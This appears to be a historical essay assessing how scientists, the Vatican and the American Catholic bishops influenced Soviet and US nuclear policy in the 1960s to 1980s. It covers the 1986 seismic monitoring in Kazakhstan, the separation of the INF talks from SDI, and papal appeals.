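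That July Velikhov had gathered scientists in Moscow to discuss what the Soviet Union should do if Washington still refused to join the moratorium. *A 'New Way of Thinking' in the Soviet Union* (Fawcett, Forer and colleagues, 1986) reports that about 120 people attended. Gorbachev met some of them, and *Pravda* put the meeting on its front page. Gorbachev might have extended the moratorium without their advice, but much of what he hoped to gain from it was foreign approval, so the scientists and campaigners who applauded it gave him a reason to continue.

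Before Gorbachev's summit with Reagan in October 1986, Soviet officials complained that their country's moratorium on nuclear testing had forced them to postpone three tests for an X-ray laser, a proposed weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to power beams against missiles. They wanted a year or two of faster testing to catch up. Holloway publishes their papers in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*. American critics thought the moratorium required no sacrifice from Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* called it a political manoeuvre that began only after the Soviet Union had finished its tests for 1985. That suspicion was reasonable for a five-month pause, but the moratorium lasted eighteen months.

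On 8 December five senior officials, including the defence minister, proposed that the Soviet Union resume nuclear testing after the first American test of 1987. In their paper, the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), they counted 23 American tests during the Soviet moratorium and warned of harm to Soviet security. They still cared about foreign opinion, and suggested a broadcast late in the week, when Western news organisations covered world events most fully. Their list of those to tell in advance included only governments, allies and international organisations. They did not mention the doctors, the scientists or the American seismologists then working in Kazakhstan.

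### Telling a test from an earthquake

The seismologists were there because of a long dispute over whether anyone could detect a secret underground test. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, which shakes the ground strongly from side to side. The slip can last several seconds and spread over many kilometres. A bomb pushes rock outwards in every direction within a fraction of a second, so it sends out a sharp compression wave with relatively little sideways shaking, and more of its energy is in rapid vibrations. Seismologists compare these parts of the signal to tell a test from an earthquake. They also work out where the tremor began, since one that started 50 kilometres down cannot be a test.

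Opponents of a test ban suggested that a country could cheat by waiting for an earthquake to hide an explosion. In September 1979, perhaps by chance, a small Soviet test in Kazakhstan took place at almost the same time as an earthquake in the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, and instruments in Norway recorded both. In vibrations of about one to three per second, only the earthquake was visible. At three to five per second, the earthquake faded and the explosion stood out as a narrow spike. The bomb's yield was half a kiloton, about 3 per cent of that of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev the two traces on an overhead projector in July 1986.

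A country could also cheat by setting off a bomb in a huge cavern to muffle the blast. Opponents of a ban said this could weaken the signal by a factor of 300, making a five-kiloton bomb look like roughly 17 tons of explosive. Von Hippel and colleagues (2026) consider that figure exaggerated. In any case, nearby stations make this kind of cheating harder because they can detect rapid vibrations that may die out before reaching distant instruments.

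### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Velikhov and von Hippel discussed outside monitoring in October 1985, at a Copenhagen conference for the centenary of the physicist Niels Bohr. Their friends' accounts differ on how far the idea had progressed. In the obituary, Velikhov tells von Hippel that the Soviet Union would be willing to let in a foreign group. In the 2019 interview he only suggests that someone credible might be invited, and the 2026 article quotes him as saying that they needed nobody's permission. The interview and the article make weaker claims, which fit better with the opposition he later met in Moscow.

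Von Hippel found three possible partners, and in May 1986 they met Velikhov in Moscow. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international group of legislators, felt unable to monitor a moratorium that the United States had not joined. The Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part. The third was the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, whose physicist Thomas Cochran had a plan for stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov signed an agreement for the Soviet Academy, and the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed for the Americans. American foundations soon gave $1 million.

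The team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July with portable seismometers and set them up on granite outcrops. It later built three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site, with permanent instruments in holes 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface. The instruments could record the rapid vibrations that help to identify explosions. American and Soviet seismologists also used chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried signals. The same bomb produces a stronger signal through some rock than through others, so an observer without this measurement can misjudge a bomb's size.

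The first recordings, from July 1986, showed earthquakes and no tests. They supported the Soviet claim to have stopped testing, but they didn't cover the first eleven months of the moratorium. The project's larger purpose was to show that the secretive Soviet government would accept foreign instruments near its test site. Foreign staff set up the stations themselves, whereas in 1963 Khrushchev had refused to let in a handful of inspectors, and the sealed stations that scientists discussed at Pugwash were a way to avoid foreign staff.

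In von Hippel's best-known story about the project, Gorbachev took the plan to the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, after the seismologists had arrived. Hardliners objected strongly, and Gorbachev afterwards suggested dropping it. Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." If this is accurate, Velikhov brought about something Gorbachev would have prevented. But von Hippel heard the story from Velikhov, who comes across very well in it, and according to the 2026 article, Velikhov spent a weekend seeking government approval before he signed. The two accounts could both be true if a few officials had agreed without asking the Politburo. The Politburo's minutes might settle the matter, but no participant quotes them.

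Velikhov used the same method again. In 1987 he and the NRDC took members of Congress to a half-built radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which Washington said violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors found it badly suited to directing interceptors, but its location did break the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation two years later and began to pull the radar down. In July 1989 Cochran and others tested radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser carrying a nuclear missile. A Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up the warhead from 70 metres away. Yuli Khariton, a leading Soviet weapons designer, had opposed the experiment.

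The most easily traced result came from a workshop in Washington in October 1991, when Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that Moscow dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Neff soon published the idea in the *New York Times*, so there is a written record of the proposal from the time. Under the resulting deal, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and supplied around half the fuel for American reactors between 1993 and 2013. Neff put the idea to the right official at the right time, though other people might have thought of it too, since Moscow needed money and Washington feared theft.

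### Washington keeps testing

The US government kept its own seismologists out of the monitoring project but allowed the NRDC to ship instruments to the Soviet Union and put stations on federal land in Nevada. DeWind's contacts in the administration helped speed this up. The government still would not join the moratorium.

The seismometers could address officials' doubts about verifying a test ban, but not their claim that the United States needed to keep testing. In December 1984, a State Department official turned down the Center for Defense Information in a letter that said nobody could be sure of verifying a ban and that, in the meantime, tests kept the American deterrent credible. A month after the seismologists reached Kazakhstan, the administration again cited verification, but officials also said they needed tests for SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear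 Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

Congress was more receptive. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey held up the first recording from Kazakhstan on the floor of the House. That month the House voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union also refrained. Von Hippel says the project had "a huge impact" there. The project gave supporters a strong answer to the charge that the Soviets would cheat, but Congress already had a resolution calling for test-ban talks before it in 1985, when the Heritage Foundation attacked the measure. The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992.

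By September 1987 the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests since ending its moratorium, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reported. Congress forced an end to American testing in October 1992, ten months after the Soviet Union dissolved. The Soviet collapse removed the main rival the tests were meant to deter, and probably did more to win senators over than recordings from 1986. The law allowed up to 15 more tests, but President Clinton decided not to conduct them.

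The ban on all tests followed in 1996 but is still not in force because it lacks nine required ratifications. It seems to have had an effect anyway. Von Hippel and colleagues count North Korea as the only nuclear-armed country to have broken it since 1998. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small secret tests, but the physicists think the administrations offered no evidence against Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence against China.

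### Separating missile cuts from SDI

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev and Reagan came close to agreeing on very large cuts. Gorbachev would accept them only in a package with limits on SDI, and Reagan refused. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate separately on medium-range missiles, and he signed the INF Treaty that December. Soviet scientists had been telling him that SDI did not deserve so much attention, so they can claim some of the credit.

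Velikhov's committee argued, mainly on grounds of cost, that the Soviet Union should not build its own SDI, because cheap countermeasures could defeat the American one. If an extra warhead costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it, the attacker can always restore deterrence for less than the defender spends to undermine it. Defenders of the package, which tied missile cuts to limits on SDI, could reply that a given number of interceptors stops a larger share of a smaller arsenal, so cutting missiles makes a defence more useful. This objection hardly applied to the INF Treaty, because the Soviet missiles the treaty abolished could not reach the American mainland.

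Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who had become a dissident, argued publicly for separating arms cuts from SDI. Gorbachev had recently let him return from internal exile. On 11 February 1987, Sakharov discussed the idea at his Moscow flat with von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists. Stone thought Moscow should ignore SDI and accept the cuts, and Sakharov said he already planned to argue this. He did so three days later at an international forum that Velikhov had organised. The Politburo approved the separation on 26 February.

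The KGB had bugged the flat, and its chief sent Gorbachev a transcript. Von Hippel and Kurokawa describe the copy that Matthew Evangelista found after the Soviet collapse. Because the KGB had no wish to promote American scientists, the transcript is unusually good evidence that their argument reached Gorbachev, but weaker evidence that he was persuaded. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages, mostly facts about the balance of forces.

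In their obituary of Velikhov, von Hippel and colleagues say that Sakharov's speech "helped persuade the Politburo". Soviet documents suggest another source for the decision. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum, which the National Security Archive (2019) calls the single most powerful argument for untying the package. Yakovlev argued from American politics and hardly mentioned Soviet security or SDI. He reasoned that Reagan would leave office in two years and the Republican right was strong, so if Gorbachev wanted a larger treaty with Reagan, he had to sign one on medium-range missiles quickly.

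Yakovlev also drew on unofficial contacts. His memorandum analysed what Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state Cyrus Vance and other prominent Americans had said in Moscow that month, on a visit for the Council on Foreign Relations, a private policy organisation. None of them represented the US government. Unofficial dialogue therefore fed into the decision, but politicians explaining US politics may have influenced it more than the physicists who gave technical advice on lasers.

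The scientists had a better claim to have reduced Moscow's fear of SDI over the previous year. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton give Velikhov and Sagdeev partial credit for this, though they think growing trust in the United States may have mattered more. Gorbachev was urging the Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI" in March 1986, well before Sakharov's speech. Before Reykjavik, his foreign policy adviser Anatoly Chernyaev had also suggested that strategic cuts need not depend at first on missile defence.

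The papers that Holloway published confirm that Velikhov had an official part in this. They list his commission's findings among the main sources for their comparison of the two countries' space weapons. But they contain little technical criticism of SDI. Vitalii Kataev, the party official who kept the papers, later regretted that Soviet specialists had paid too little attention to American critics such as Garwin. The Americans' arguments apparently had less influence on the government's papers than on the discussions at the scientists' meetings.

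It is also hard to tell whether ideas were moving from Western scientists to the Soviets or the other way. In October 1987 von Hippel and three West Europeans wrote to Gorbachev proposing deep, unequal cuts in tanks and other weapons suited to invasion. Gorbachev replied that the proposal was very close to his own thinking, and a 1990 treaty followed similar lines. But von Hippel acknowledges that Andrei Kokoshin, a Soviet analyst who already favoured the idea, "may have planted the seed" for the letter. Gorbachev's advisers could use foreign scientists to repeat and strengthen advice they were already giving him.

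Better records may exist, but Savranskaya and Blanton point out that the archives of the Soviet General Staff, which planned the country's wars, remain closed. Evangelista found less than he had hoped in the archives that did open, according to notes of a 1994 conversation in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

### Money, Reagan and Gorbachev's own beliefs

Economic strain gave Gorbachev a strong reason to seek agreements. Before Reykjavik he told the Politburo that a new round of the arms race would be "beyond our strength", according to Chernyaev's notes. But economic strain does not explain why he let foreigners monitor a test site or chose medium-range missiles first.

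Reagan's admirers credit American pressure, and they have a reasonable argument about the INF Treaty. Gorbachev described the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany as a gun held to the Soviet temple, and the treaty he signed was essentially what Reagan had proposed in 1981. Reagan's refusal to bargain over SDI also left separate negotiations as the only way forward. But Savranskaya and Blanton find that Gorbachev agreed to separate negotiations as his fear of SDI faded, the opposite of what we would expect if that fear had forced him to agree. Dobrynin thought that Reagan's hostility had made Moscow more stubborn before 1985.

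Gorbachev's own convictions explain more. Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* describes a moral repugnance toward nuclear weapons so strong that he may not have wanted to know more about the arsenal than he had to. Soviet military planners also had doubts, having concluded by the 1970s that a nuclear war in Europe would destroy the armies meant to win it. The General Staff drafted his January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. It expected Washington to refuse, and hoped to keep the Soviet advantage in conventional forces if Washington accepted. Gorbachev took the plan seriously and used it to commit the General Staff to deep cuts.

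Velikhov and his American friends were already meeting in 1983, while the two governments were deadlocked. Their discussions may have helped bring about a Soviet halt to anti-satellite tests that August, as the 1989 Physics Today article claims, but they could not advance the missile talks. The main change in 1985 was that the new Soviet leader, Gorbachev, wanted their advice. He would probably have agreed to the INF Treaty without them, since Yakovlev and Chernyaev had political reasons for separating it from SDI, and a Soviet government paper for Reykjavik did not expect full deployment of space defences until after 2010. The monitoring project is less likely to have happened without the scientists, because no Soviet ministry is known to have proposed it and the US government had refused to take part.

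## The Vatican's nuclear diplomacy: the Cuban crisis, the Academy and missile defence

Velikhov and Garwin also attended conferences at the Vatican. *The Vatican's Nuclear Diplomacy from the Cold War to the Present* (Bateman, 2019) describes how the Pontifical Academy of Sciences became a forum for scientists from both blocs in the 1980s. Popes had been warning about atomic energy since 1943, when Pius XII did so at the urging of the German physicist Max Planck, two years before the first atomic bomb.

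A pope can get a letter to any head of government, and most will receive his envoys. This makes the first two of the four links, contact and delivery, easier to establish for the Vatican than for Pugwash. But it is no easier to show the other two, that a leader changed his mind and that he would otherwise have acted differently.

### The appeal of October 1962

On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop ships bringing more weapons. Cousins and Felix Morlion, the priest from Rome, were at the Andover meeting that week. In Cousins's account, Morlion called the Vatican and Cousins called the White House to find out whether a papal appeal would be welcome.

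Other accounts differ about who called whom. *John XXIII and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a blog post based on Meriol Trevor's biography of the pope, says that Cousins phoned the Vatican himself on 24 October and, when Pope John worried about offending the Soviet side, assured him that both governments could check the text first. Vatican Radio's *Pope John XXIII and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) says that Kennedy contacted Cousins a day earlier in "one last attempt at dialogue". That would make the appeal Kennedy's idea, a claim that needs better support than a radio feature made fifty years later.

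The pope spoke in French and blamed neither side. He begged heads of state to hear the cry for peace and to keep negotiating, but suggested no terms.

| October 1962 | The crisis | The appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Kennedy reveals the missiles and announces a blockade | |
| 23 | Khrushchev orders most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back | Kennedy contacts Cousins, according to Vatican Radio |
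| 24 | The blockade begins, and Washington learns that ships have stopped or turned | The Vatican gives the Soviet embassy in Rome the pope's message |
| 25 | Khrushchev tells colleagues he is ready to remove the missiles if Kennedy promises not to invade Cuba | The pope broadcasts his appeal |
| 26 | Khrushchev offers Kennedy this bargain by letter | *Pravda* prints the appeal |
| 27 | Khrushchev also demands that American missiles leave Turkey, and Robert Kennedy secretly promises that they will | |
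| 28 | Khrushchev announces the withdrawal | |

Khrushchev ordered the ships to turn back a day before the Vatican delivered the pope's message, so the message cannot have been the cause. Vatican Radio reverses this sequence, describing the appeal as made behind the scenes before the ships went home.

The appeal could have affected the withdrawal, because a message handed over in Rome on the 24th could have reached Khrushchev before he met his colleagues the next day. But he had also just received a letter in which Kennedy conceded nothing, and American forces were preparing to attack Cuba. Meanwhile, U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, had made a concrete proposal that both leaders suspend the arms shipments and the blockade while they talked. Khrushchev accepted it on the 25th.

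Crisis Magazine's *A War Prevented*, a Catholic account, argues that the appeal gave Khrushchev "a way out", because he could now withdraw as a man of peace. This is reasonable, since Kennedy insisted on keeping the Turkish promise secret and Khrushchev needed another public explanation for his retreat. Someone senior must also have approved printing a pope's words in *Pravda*, the Communist Party's own newspaper. But Soviet editors had another motive for printing them. The Americans were the ones stopping ships, so an appeal for talks put more pressure on Washington than on Moscow. And when Khrushchev announced the withdrawal, which was the time to use the appeal as an excuse, he cited Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba and did not mention the pope.

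According to Cousins, Khrushchev said in December that he was grateful for the pope's appeal, and he sent Christmas greetings to Rome. But Cousins had come to Moscow on the Vatican's behalf, at a time when Khrushchev wanted better relations with the Church. His thanks are good evidence that the appeal reached him and that he liked it, but we can learn little from them about why he withdrew the missiles.

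Catholic writers tend to claim more than this. The Vatican's newspaper, L'Osservatore Romano (2022), writes that John "tried to mediate" between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and *Cuban Crisis Missile and Diplomatic Mediation of Pope John XXIII* (2024) calls his mediation "extraordinary". A mediator usually carries proposals between the sides or suggests terms, but the broadcast did neither. The website of Vatican City State describes his words as "strongly persuasive" on the consciences of both leaders. It also puts the moment of greatest danger between 14 and 19 October, before Kennedy had told Moscow that he knew about the missiles.

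Other accounts say the pope acted earlier. Vatican Radio's *Blessed John XXIII and the Cuban missile crisis* (2014) says he was "working behind the scenes" to avoid the confrontation. Bordoni (2022), in *John XXIII's appeal to States to heed "anguished cry for peace"*, places the pope's 12 October speech to diplomats "amid the unfolding Cuban Missile Crisis", though American planes did not photograph the missiles until 14 October. These accounts are not independent of one another either. Vatican Radio's 2012 feature and the Crisis Magazine article use nearly the same words to say that Khrushchev could now look like a man of peace and that he withdrew "two days later".

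At most, the appeal may have made Khrushchev a little more comfortable with a decision he had much stronger reasons to take. Its effect on relations between Moscow and the Vatican is clearer, because the contacts at Andover led to Cousins's first trip and then to the release of Archbishop Slipyi.

### *Pacem in Terris*

In April 1963, less than six months after the crisis and two months before his death, John issued the encyclical *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth"). He addressed this formal letter of papal teaching to all people of good will as well as to Catholics.

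Catholic thinking about war had long rested on the just war tradition, which allows a legitimate government to fight for a just cause if the war will not do more harm than the injustice it is meant to stop. Pius XII had argued that nuclear weapons would kill too many civilians to meet this test, but he still thought a country could rightly defend itself by force. John went further, writing that in the atomic age it no longer made sense to treat war as a way to put right a violation of justice.

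In his 1963 encyclical Pacem in Terris, Pope John XXIII accepted that nuclear weapons might deter an attack. But he thought lasting peace required mutual trust, which equal arsenals could not provide, and he called for a ban on nuclear weapons with an effective system of control. He also warned that testing itself was dangerous and objected to the cost of the arms race. The encyclical may have helped make that summer's test ban treaty popular among Catholics, but the treaty's terms had already been drafted.

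### Four delegations

On 7 and 8 October 1981, fourteen specialists met at the Pontifical Academy to discuss what nuclear war would do to human health. In an interview for Web of Stories, Howard Hiatt, then dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, recalled writing the paper that Pope John Paul II sent to the leaders of the nuclear powers. The pope attached the text to his *Letter of His Holiness John Paul II to H.E. Ismat T. Kittani* (1981), addressed to the president of the United Nations General Assembly.

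The specialists made a medical argument, estimating that a one-megaton bomb exploded over the centre of a city of about two million people would kill 250,000 and severely injure 500,000. If the area had 18,000 hospital beds, no more than 5,000 would remain relatively undamaged, or one for every hundred of the severely injured. Many of them would die even with a bed. The paper describes a twenty-year-old man whom a Boston hospital treated for burns after a car accident. He received about 140 litres of plasma and 147 litres of red blood cells and had six operations, but died on his thirty-third day there. The specialists reasoned that when doctors cannot treat a disease, they have to prevent it. They admitted that they had no expertise in security, and recommended only that governments never use nuclear weapons in war and reduce their numbers gradually and in a balanced way.

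John Paul II asked the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France to receive delegations bringing the study. The Reagan Library's *The Vatican*, a folder of White House papers from 1981, contains the staff's discussion of his 25 November letter to Reagan. One official did not object to a papal "missile" on disarmament aimed at both Reagan and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. On 4 December James Nance, then running the National Security Council staff, advised Reagan to see what was in the study before deciding about the delegation. He wanted to avoid any suggestion that the Vatican was equating the two superpowers.

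Reagan received the delegation on 14 December. Hiatt came with the physicist Victor Weisskopf and the biologists David Baltimore and Marshall Nirenberg, and Archbishop Pio Laghi, the pope's representative in Washington, accompanied them. Hiatt told Reagan that a one-megaton bomb exploding over the White House would kill 600,000 people at once. He added that a dozen patients in the condition Reagan was in after a gunman shot him that March would have overwhelmed the hospital that saved him.

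The scientists left encouraged, saying that Reagan seemed aware of the dangers and seemed to agree that nuclear war must be prevented, according to The Georgia Bulletin's *Vatican Delegates Visit Reagan* (1981), a Catholic news report. Hiatt went further that night. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Hiatt Meets Reagan On Nuclear Threat* (1981), he said Reagan had "acknowledged" that a nuclear exchange would end civilisation as we know it, and that no one could reconcile this with the idea of winning or surviving such a war. Weisskopf remembered the meeting less warmly. He recalled that it lasted about 15 minutes and that Reagan did not ask them to sit down. Reagan also told them that the United States had to negotiate from strength, which he thought it lacked.

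Both men could be describing the same conversation, because Reagan could accept everything in the study without changing any policy. Supporters of deterrence also think nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and they want the weapons to prevent one. The doctors had shown that prevention was the only hope but had deliberately not said which policy would achieve it.

Time reported that other delegations visited Margaret Thatcher, François Mitterrand and Brezhnev within days. Weisskopf said all three gave the delegations more time than Reagan had. Brezhnev's reply was friendly but not binding, and he offered to work further with the Vatican on the subject.

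### What the White House did next

The visit to Reagan also came at a bad time. Poland's communist government had imposed martial law the day before, and the president was trying to coordinate a response with a Polish pope. The key facts that the Reagan Foundation prints above Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1981) for 14 December include a telephone call with the pope about Poland and a meeting with the head of the Federal Reserve, but not the meeting with the scientists. Those for the next day describe his meeting with Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, the Vatican's secretary of state, as a discussion of Poland, though Reagan later told the pope that they had talked thoroughly about nuclear war. An editor chose these highlights, so they are weak evidence of what mattered to Reagan, but the papers written at the time give the same impression.

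On 5 January 1982 Dennis Blair, a member of the National Security Council staff, noticed that nobody had acknowledged the study and sent up a reply that, in his words, "closes the loop". Reagan signed the letter on 11 January. In it he said he shared the pope's horror at nuclear war, which he called the "last epidemic of mankind". The doctors had used almost the same phrase, so their argument had at least reached the people who prepared the letter.

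Reagan's reply promised the pope nothing new. Reagan mentioned his proposal to eliminate all intermediate-range missiles, which led to the INF Treaty six years later, but he had announced it on 18 November, a week before the pope wrote to him. The final letter was cooler than a draft the State Department had sent over three days before the scientists' visit. In the draft, Reagan accepted the pope's "injunction" that leaders of great nations had a special moral duty to remove the danger of war. That sentence was no longer there in January, perhaps only because the new letter was shorter.

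Aleteia (2026), a Catholic news site, introduces this letter by stating that by 11 January "Reagan's vision was clear". The letter is weak evidence for that, because the president's staff prepared it and cleared it with the State Department and the speechwriters. Reagan began to say something similar in his own name that April, when he told a radio audience that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The scientists may have contributed to that, but he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and by the spring of 1982 a large American movement for a freeze on nuclear arsenals gave him a political reason to say so.

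The US government still refuses to release three letters that the pope sent Reagan in November and December 1981, and confirmed the refusal in 2013. Nance's summary of the first letter mentions only one specific request, that Reagan meet the delegation, which Reagan granted. The full letters might show that the pope asked for something more.

### Deterrence as a step, and a declaration against first use

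The Reagan Library's *The Vatican* (2025), a second White House folder, covers the first half of 1982 and is mostly about Poland, but it includes the text that John Paul read to Reagan when they met on 7 June. The pope asked for negotiations that would end the arms race and free up money to feed the hungry, but he didn't name any weapon or criticise any American policy.

In a message to the United Nations General Assembly that month, John Paul also judged that deterrence could be morally acceptable for the time being, as a step towards progressive disarmament. Deterrence is a hard question for anyone who believes that using nuclear weapons would be wrong, since it works by threatening to use them. Paul VI, pope from 1963 to 1978, had called the peace it produced "a tragic illusion".

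John XXIII had already accepted that nuclear weapons might deter, so this was a smaller change than Bateman suggests in considering it a break with more than three decades of Vatican policy. John Paul added that deterrence was morally permissible on the condition that it led towards disarmament. Governments defending their arsenals and critics pressing them to disarm could both quote him. The American bishops relied on both the permission and the condition in their own letter on nuclear weapons the following year.

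The academy's scientists went further than the pope. On 24 September 1982 they presented him with a declaration that scientists from 36 national academies had helped prepare. Hiatt reported "virtual unanimity" about the text in a letter, according to a catalogue note at the National Library of Medicine. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Declaration on Prevention of Nuclear War* (1982) estimates that the world's 50,000 nuclear weapons had the force of a million Hiroshima bombs. The scientists called on every nation never to use nuclear weapons first, to negotiate verifiable cuts and to keep existing agreements. They wrote that as long as the weapons existed, their only purpose must be to deter nuclear war.

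Unlike the medical study, the declaration made a policy proposal, and it favoured the Soviet Union's official position. Brezhnev had promised in June that the Soviet Union would not use nuclear weapons first. NATO refused to make the same promise because it relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter an invasion by larger Soviet armies, and it kept that policy after the declaration. Soviet scientists could therefore support the text without contradicting their government, but American scientists could not. The near-unanimity is thus better evidence of the Americans' independence than of agreement between the two governments.

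The scientists also wrote that there was "no prospect" of defences good enough to protect cities, because even one bomb that got through could cause massive destruction. Six months later, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop missile defences.

### Both superpowers lobby the pope

Reagan argued for SDI on moral as well as military grounds, saying that a defence would protect people, whereas deterrence threatened to kill them. Both the American bishops and the head of the US Navy had questioned whether it was right to rely on that threat for ever. The pope's approval would have made the moral argument much stronger, while his disapproval could have hurt SDI in Congress and in Catholic countries of western Europe.

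Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, had the job of preventing that disapproval. *How the Americans got the Catholic Church on side* (Vallely, 1997) reports on a BBC documentary in which Walters described his visits to the pope. He brought satellite photographs, including one of 13 Soviet missile silos, and told John Paul that their warheads meant "the death of 130 American cities". He also explained why Washington was cutting social services while spending more on weapons. "He did not criticise our defence programmes and that was all we wanted," Walters said.

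Walters was describing his own success, and he overstated it slightly, because the pope did complain in public that projects for weapons systems in space were making arms talks harder. Walters is more believable when he says the Americans wanted the pope's silence, since a man boasting about a secret alliance with the pope would be unlikely to invent such a modest aim.

An American team briefed senior Vatican clergy and the Vatican's astronomers on SDI in January 1986, according to a declassified CIA memorandum cited by Bateman. The clergy were unconvinced, and several told the US ambassador that they could not possibly support a military programme that might take "food from the mouths of the poor". Many members of the academy objected because they feared that missile defence would make the arms race worse.

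In 1985 the academy began to prepare a report on what SDI would do to the strategic balance. When the Reagan administration found out, it lobbied the Vatican not to publish. At about the same time, the Soviet foreign minister flew to Rome and tried to persuade the pope to criticise SDI publicly. John Paul did not, and he made sure that the report, which Vallely describes as strongly critical, never appeared.

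Critics of close ties between Washington and the Vatican had worried that the US government would press the academy not to criticise Star Wars, as opponents called SDI, according to the American Christian magazine Sojourners. But the pope might have stopped the report even if no American had asked him to. Bateman writes that John Paul in no way wanted to appear to be supporting a Soviet cause. The Soviet visit probably made it harder for the scientists to publish their criticism, because Moscow had openly asked for a condemnation and publication would have looked like agreeing to that request.

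The Americans continued their efforts after the report was dropped. Reagan Library's *CO 170 Vatican City (400000-444999)* (2024), a file of White House correspondence, includes a memorandum to Reagan from Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, about his meeting with the pope in Florence on 19 October 1986, a week after the Reykjavik summit. Weinberger told the pope that the Soviets had prevented very large arms cuts by insisting that SDI be ended, and that SDI was the first strategic programme designed "to protect people and to destroy weapons". John Paul thanked him for the briefing and said, "we are for peace, of course, but we are not for pacifists -- unilateral pacifists".

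Weinberger was pleased and told the pope that Reagan believed the same. But the pope had rejected one-sided disarmament, which almost no critic of SDI was proposing, and had said nothing for or against missile defence itself. Weinberger wrote the memorandum three days later for a president who badly wanted good news about SDI, so he would surely have reported an endorsement if he had heard one.

Neither superpower got the public support it wanted, but the Vatican's silence was acceptable to Washington and of no use to Moscow. The scientists lost the most, because the report would have put the name of the pope's own academy behind their technical case against missile defence. It would probably have added little to the case itself, which was already public in the 1982 declaration and in the work of Garwin and others. Reagan had given Hiatt and his colleagues a hearing in 1981 because John Paul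 asked him to, but their connection to John Paul also allowed him to withhold what they wrote. The leaders of Pugwash had no such patron and had to reach presidents on their own, but they could publish without a pope's approval.

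## Church statements, public opinion and government reactions

The American Catholic bishops seldom had the kind of access that lets a pope send scientists to see a president, but their church had about 50 million members who voted, paid taxes and served in the armed forces. If the bishops affected nuclear policy, they probably did so by changing those members' opinions, which polls can measure. *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter (a formal statement of teaching) that the bishops adopted in 1983, is the best case to examine. The bishops published their drafts, the Reagan administration answered them in public, and a national survey asked Americans about military spending before and after the letter.

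### The letter and its drafts

The bishops had already said they would tolerate nuclear weapons as a deterrent only while negotiations to eliminate them were making progress. Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order* quotes their further view that "the declared intent to use" strategic nuclear weapons was wrong. After a meeting in November 1980, they set up a committee, chaired by Joseph Bernardin, to write a longer statement. The bishops received a first draft in June 1982 and a second that November, according to a note in the printed edition of the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983).

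The second draft alarmed the White House. In it, the committee condemned any first use of nuclear weapons and any threat to use them, according to The Press' *Catholic bishops end their N-summit* (1983). This meant rejecting NATO's strategy. The committee also called for "clear public resistance" to the idea of a "winnable" nuclear war, according to Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb*, and for a "halt" to the testing, production and deployment of new strategic weapons.

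William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser and a Catholic, replied with an open letter to Bernardin. According to Time's *Bishops and the Bomb*, he wrote that he and Reagan were "especially troubled" that the draft ignored American proposals for steep cuts in nuclear arsenals. The administration feared that the bishops would build pressure for one-sided disarmament and so weaken American negotiators.

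Some European Catholics worried about giving up first use of nuclear weapons. Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops* argues that this was an old Soviet demand, meant to shake West Germany's faith in American protection. The East German party newspaper had recently printed parts of the draft. In January 1983 American and European bishops discussed the draft for two days at the Vatican. Reuters reported that the Americans had asked for the meeting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bishops end Vatican talks on A-arms pastoral letter* quotes Bernardin as saying afterwards that the bishops agreed on principles and differed only over "the application of those principles to concrete reality". He expected no serious changes, though the committee might affirm the right of self-defence and say more about relations between the superpowers.

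The third draft, published in April, asked for a "curb" on new weapons instead of a "halt". Education Week (1983) reported that Bernardin acknowledged the committee had made the letter more "flexible", in line with the views of the administration and some conservative clergy. This is good evidence of influence, because a churchman gains little by admitting that he softened moral teaching to suit a government. The State Department's spokesman praised the draft for noting Soviet ambitions and for separating binding principles from judgements about how to apply them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US welcomes a change in bishops' A-arms letter*. The added material on the Soviet Union was what Clark wanted, but Bernardin had also predicted it after the Vatican meeting, so either Clark's wishes or that meeting could explain it.

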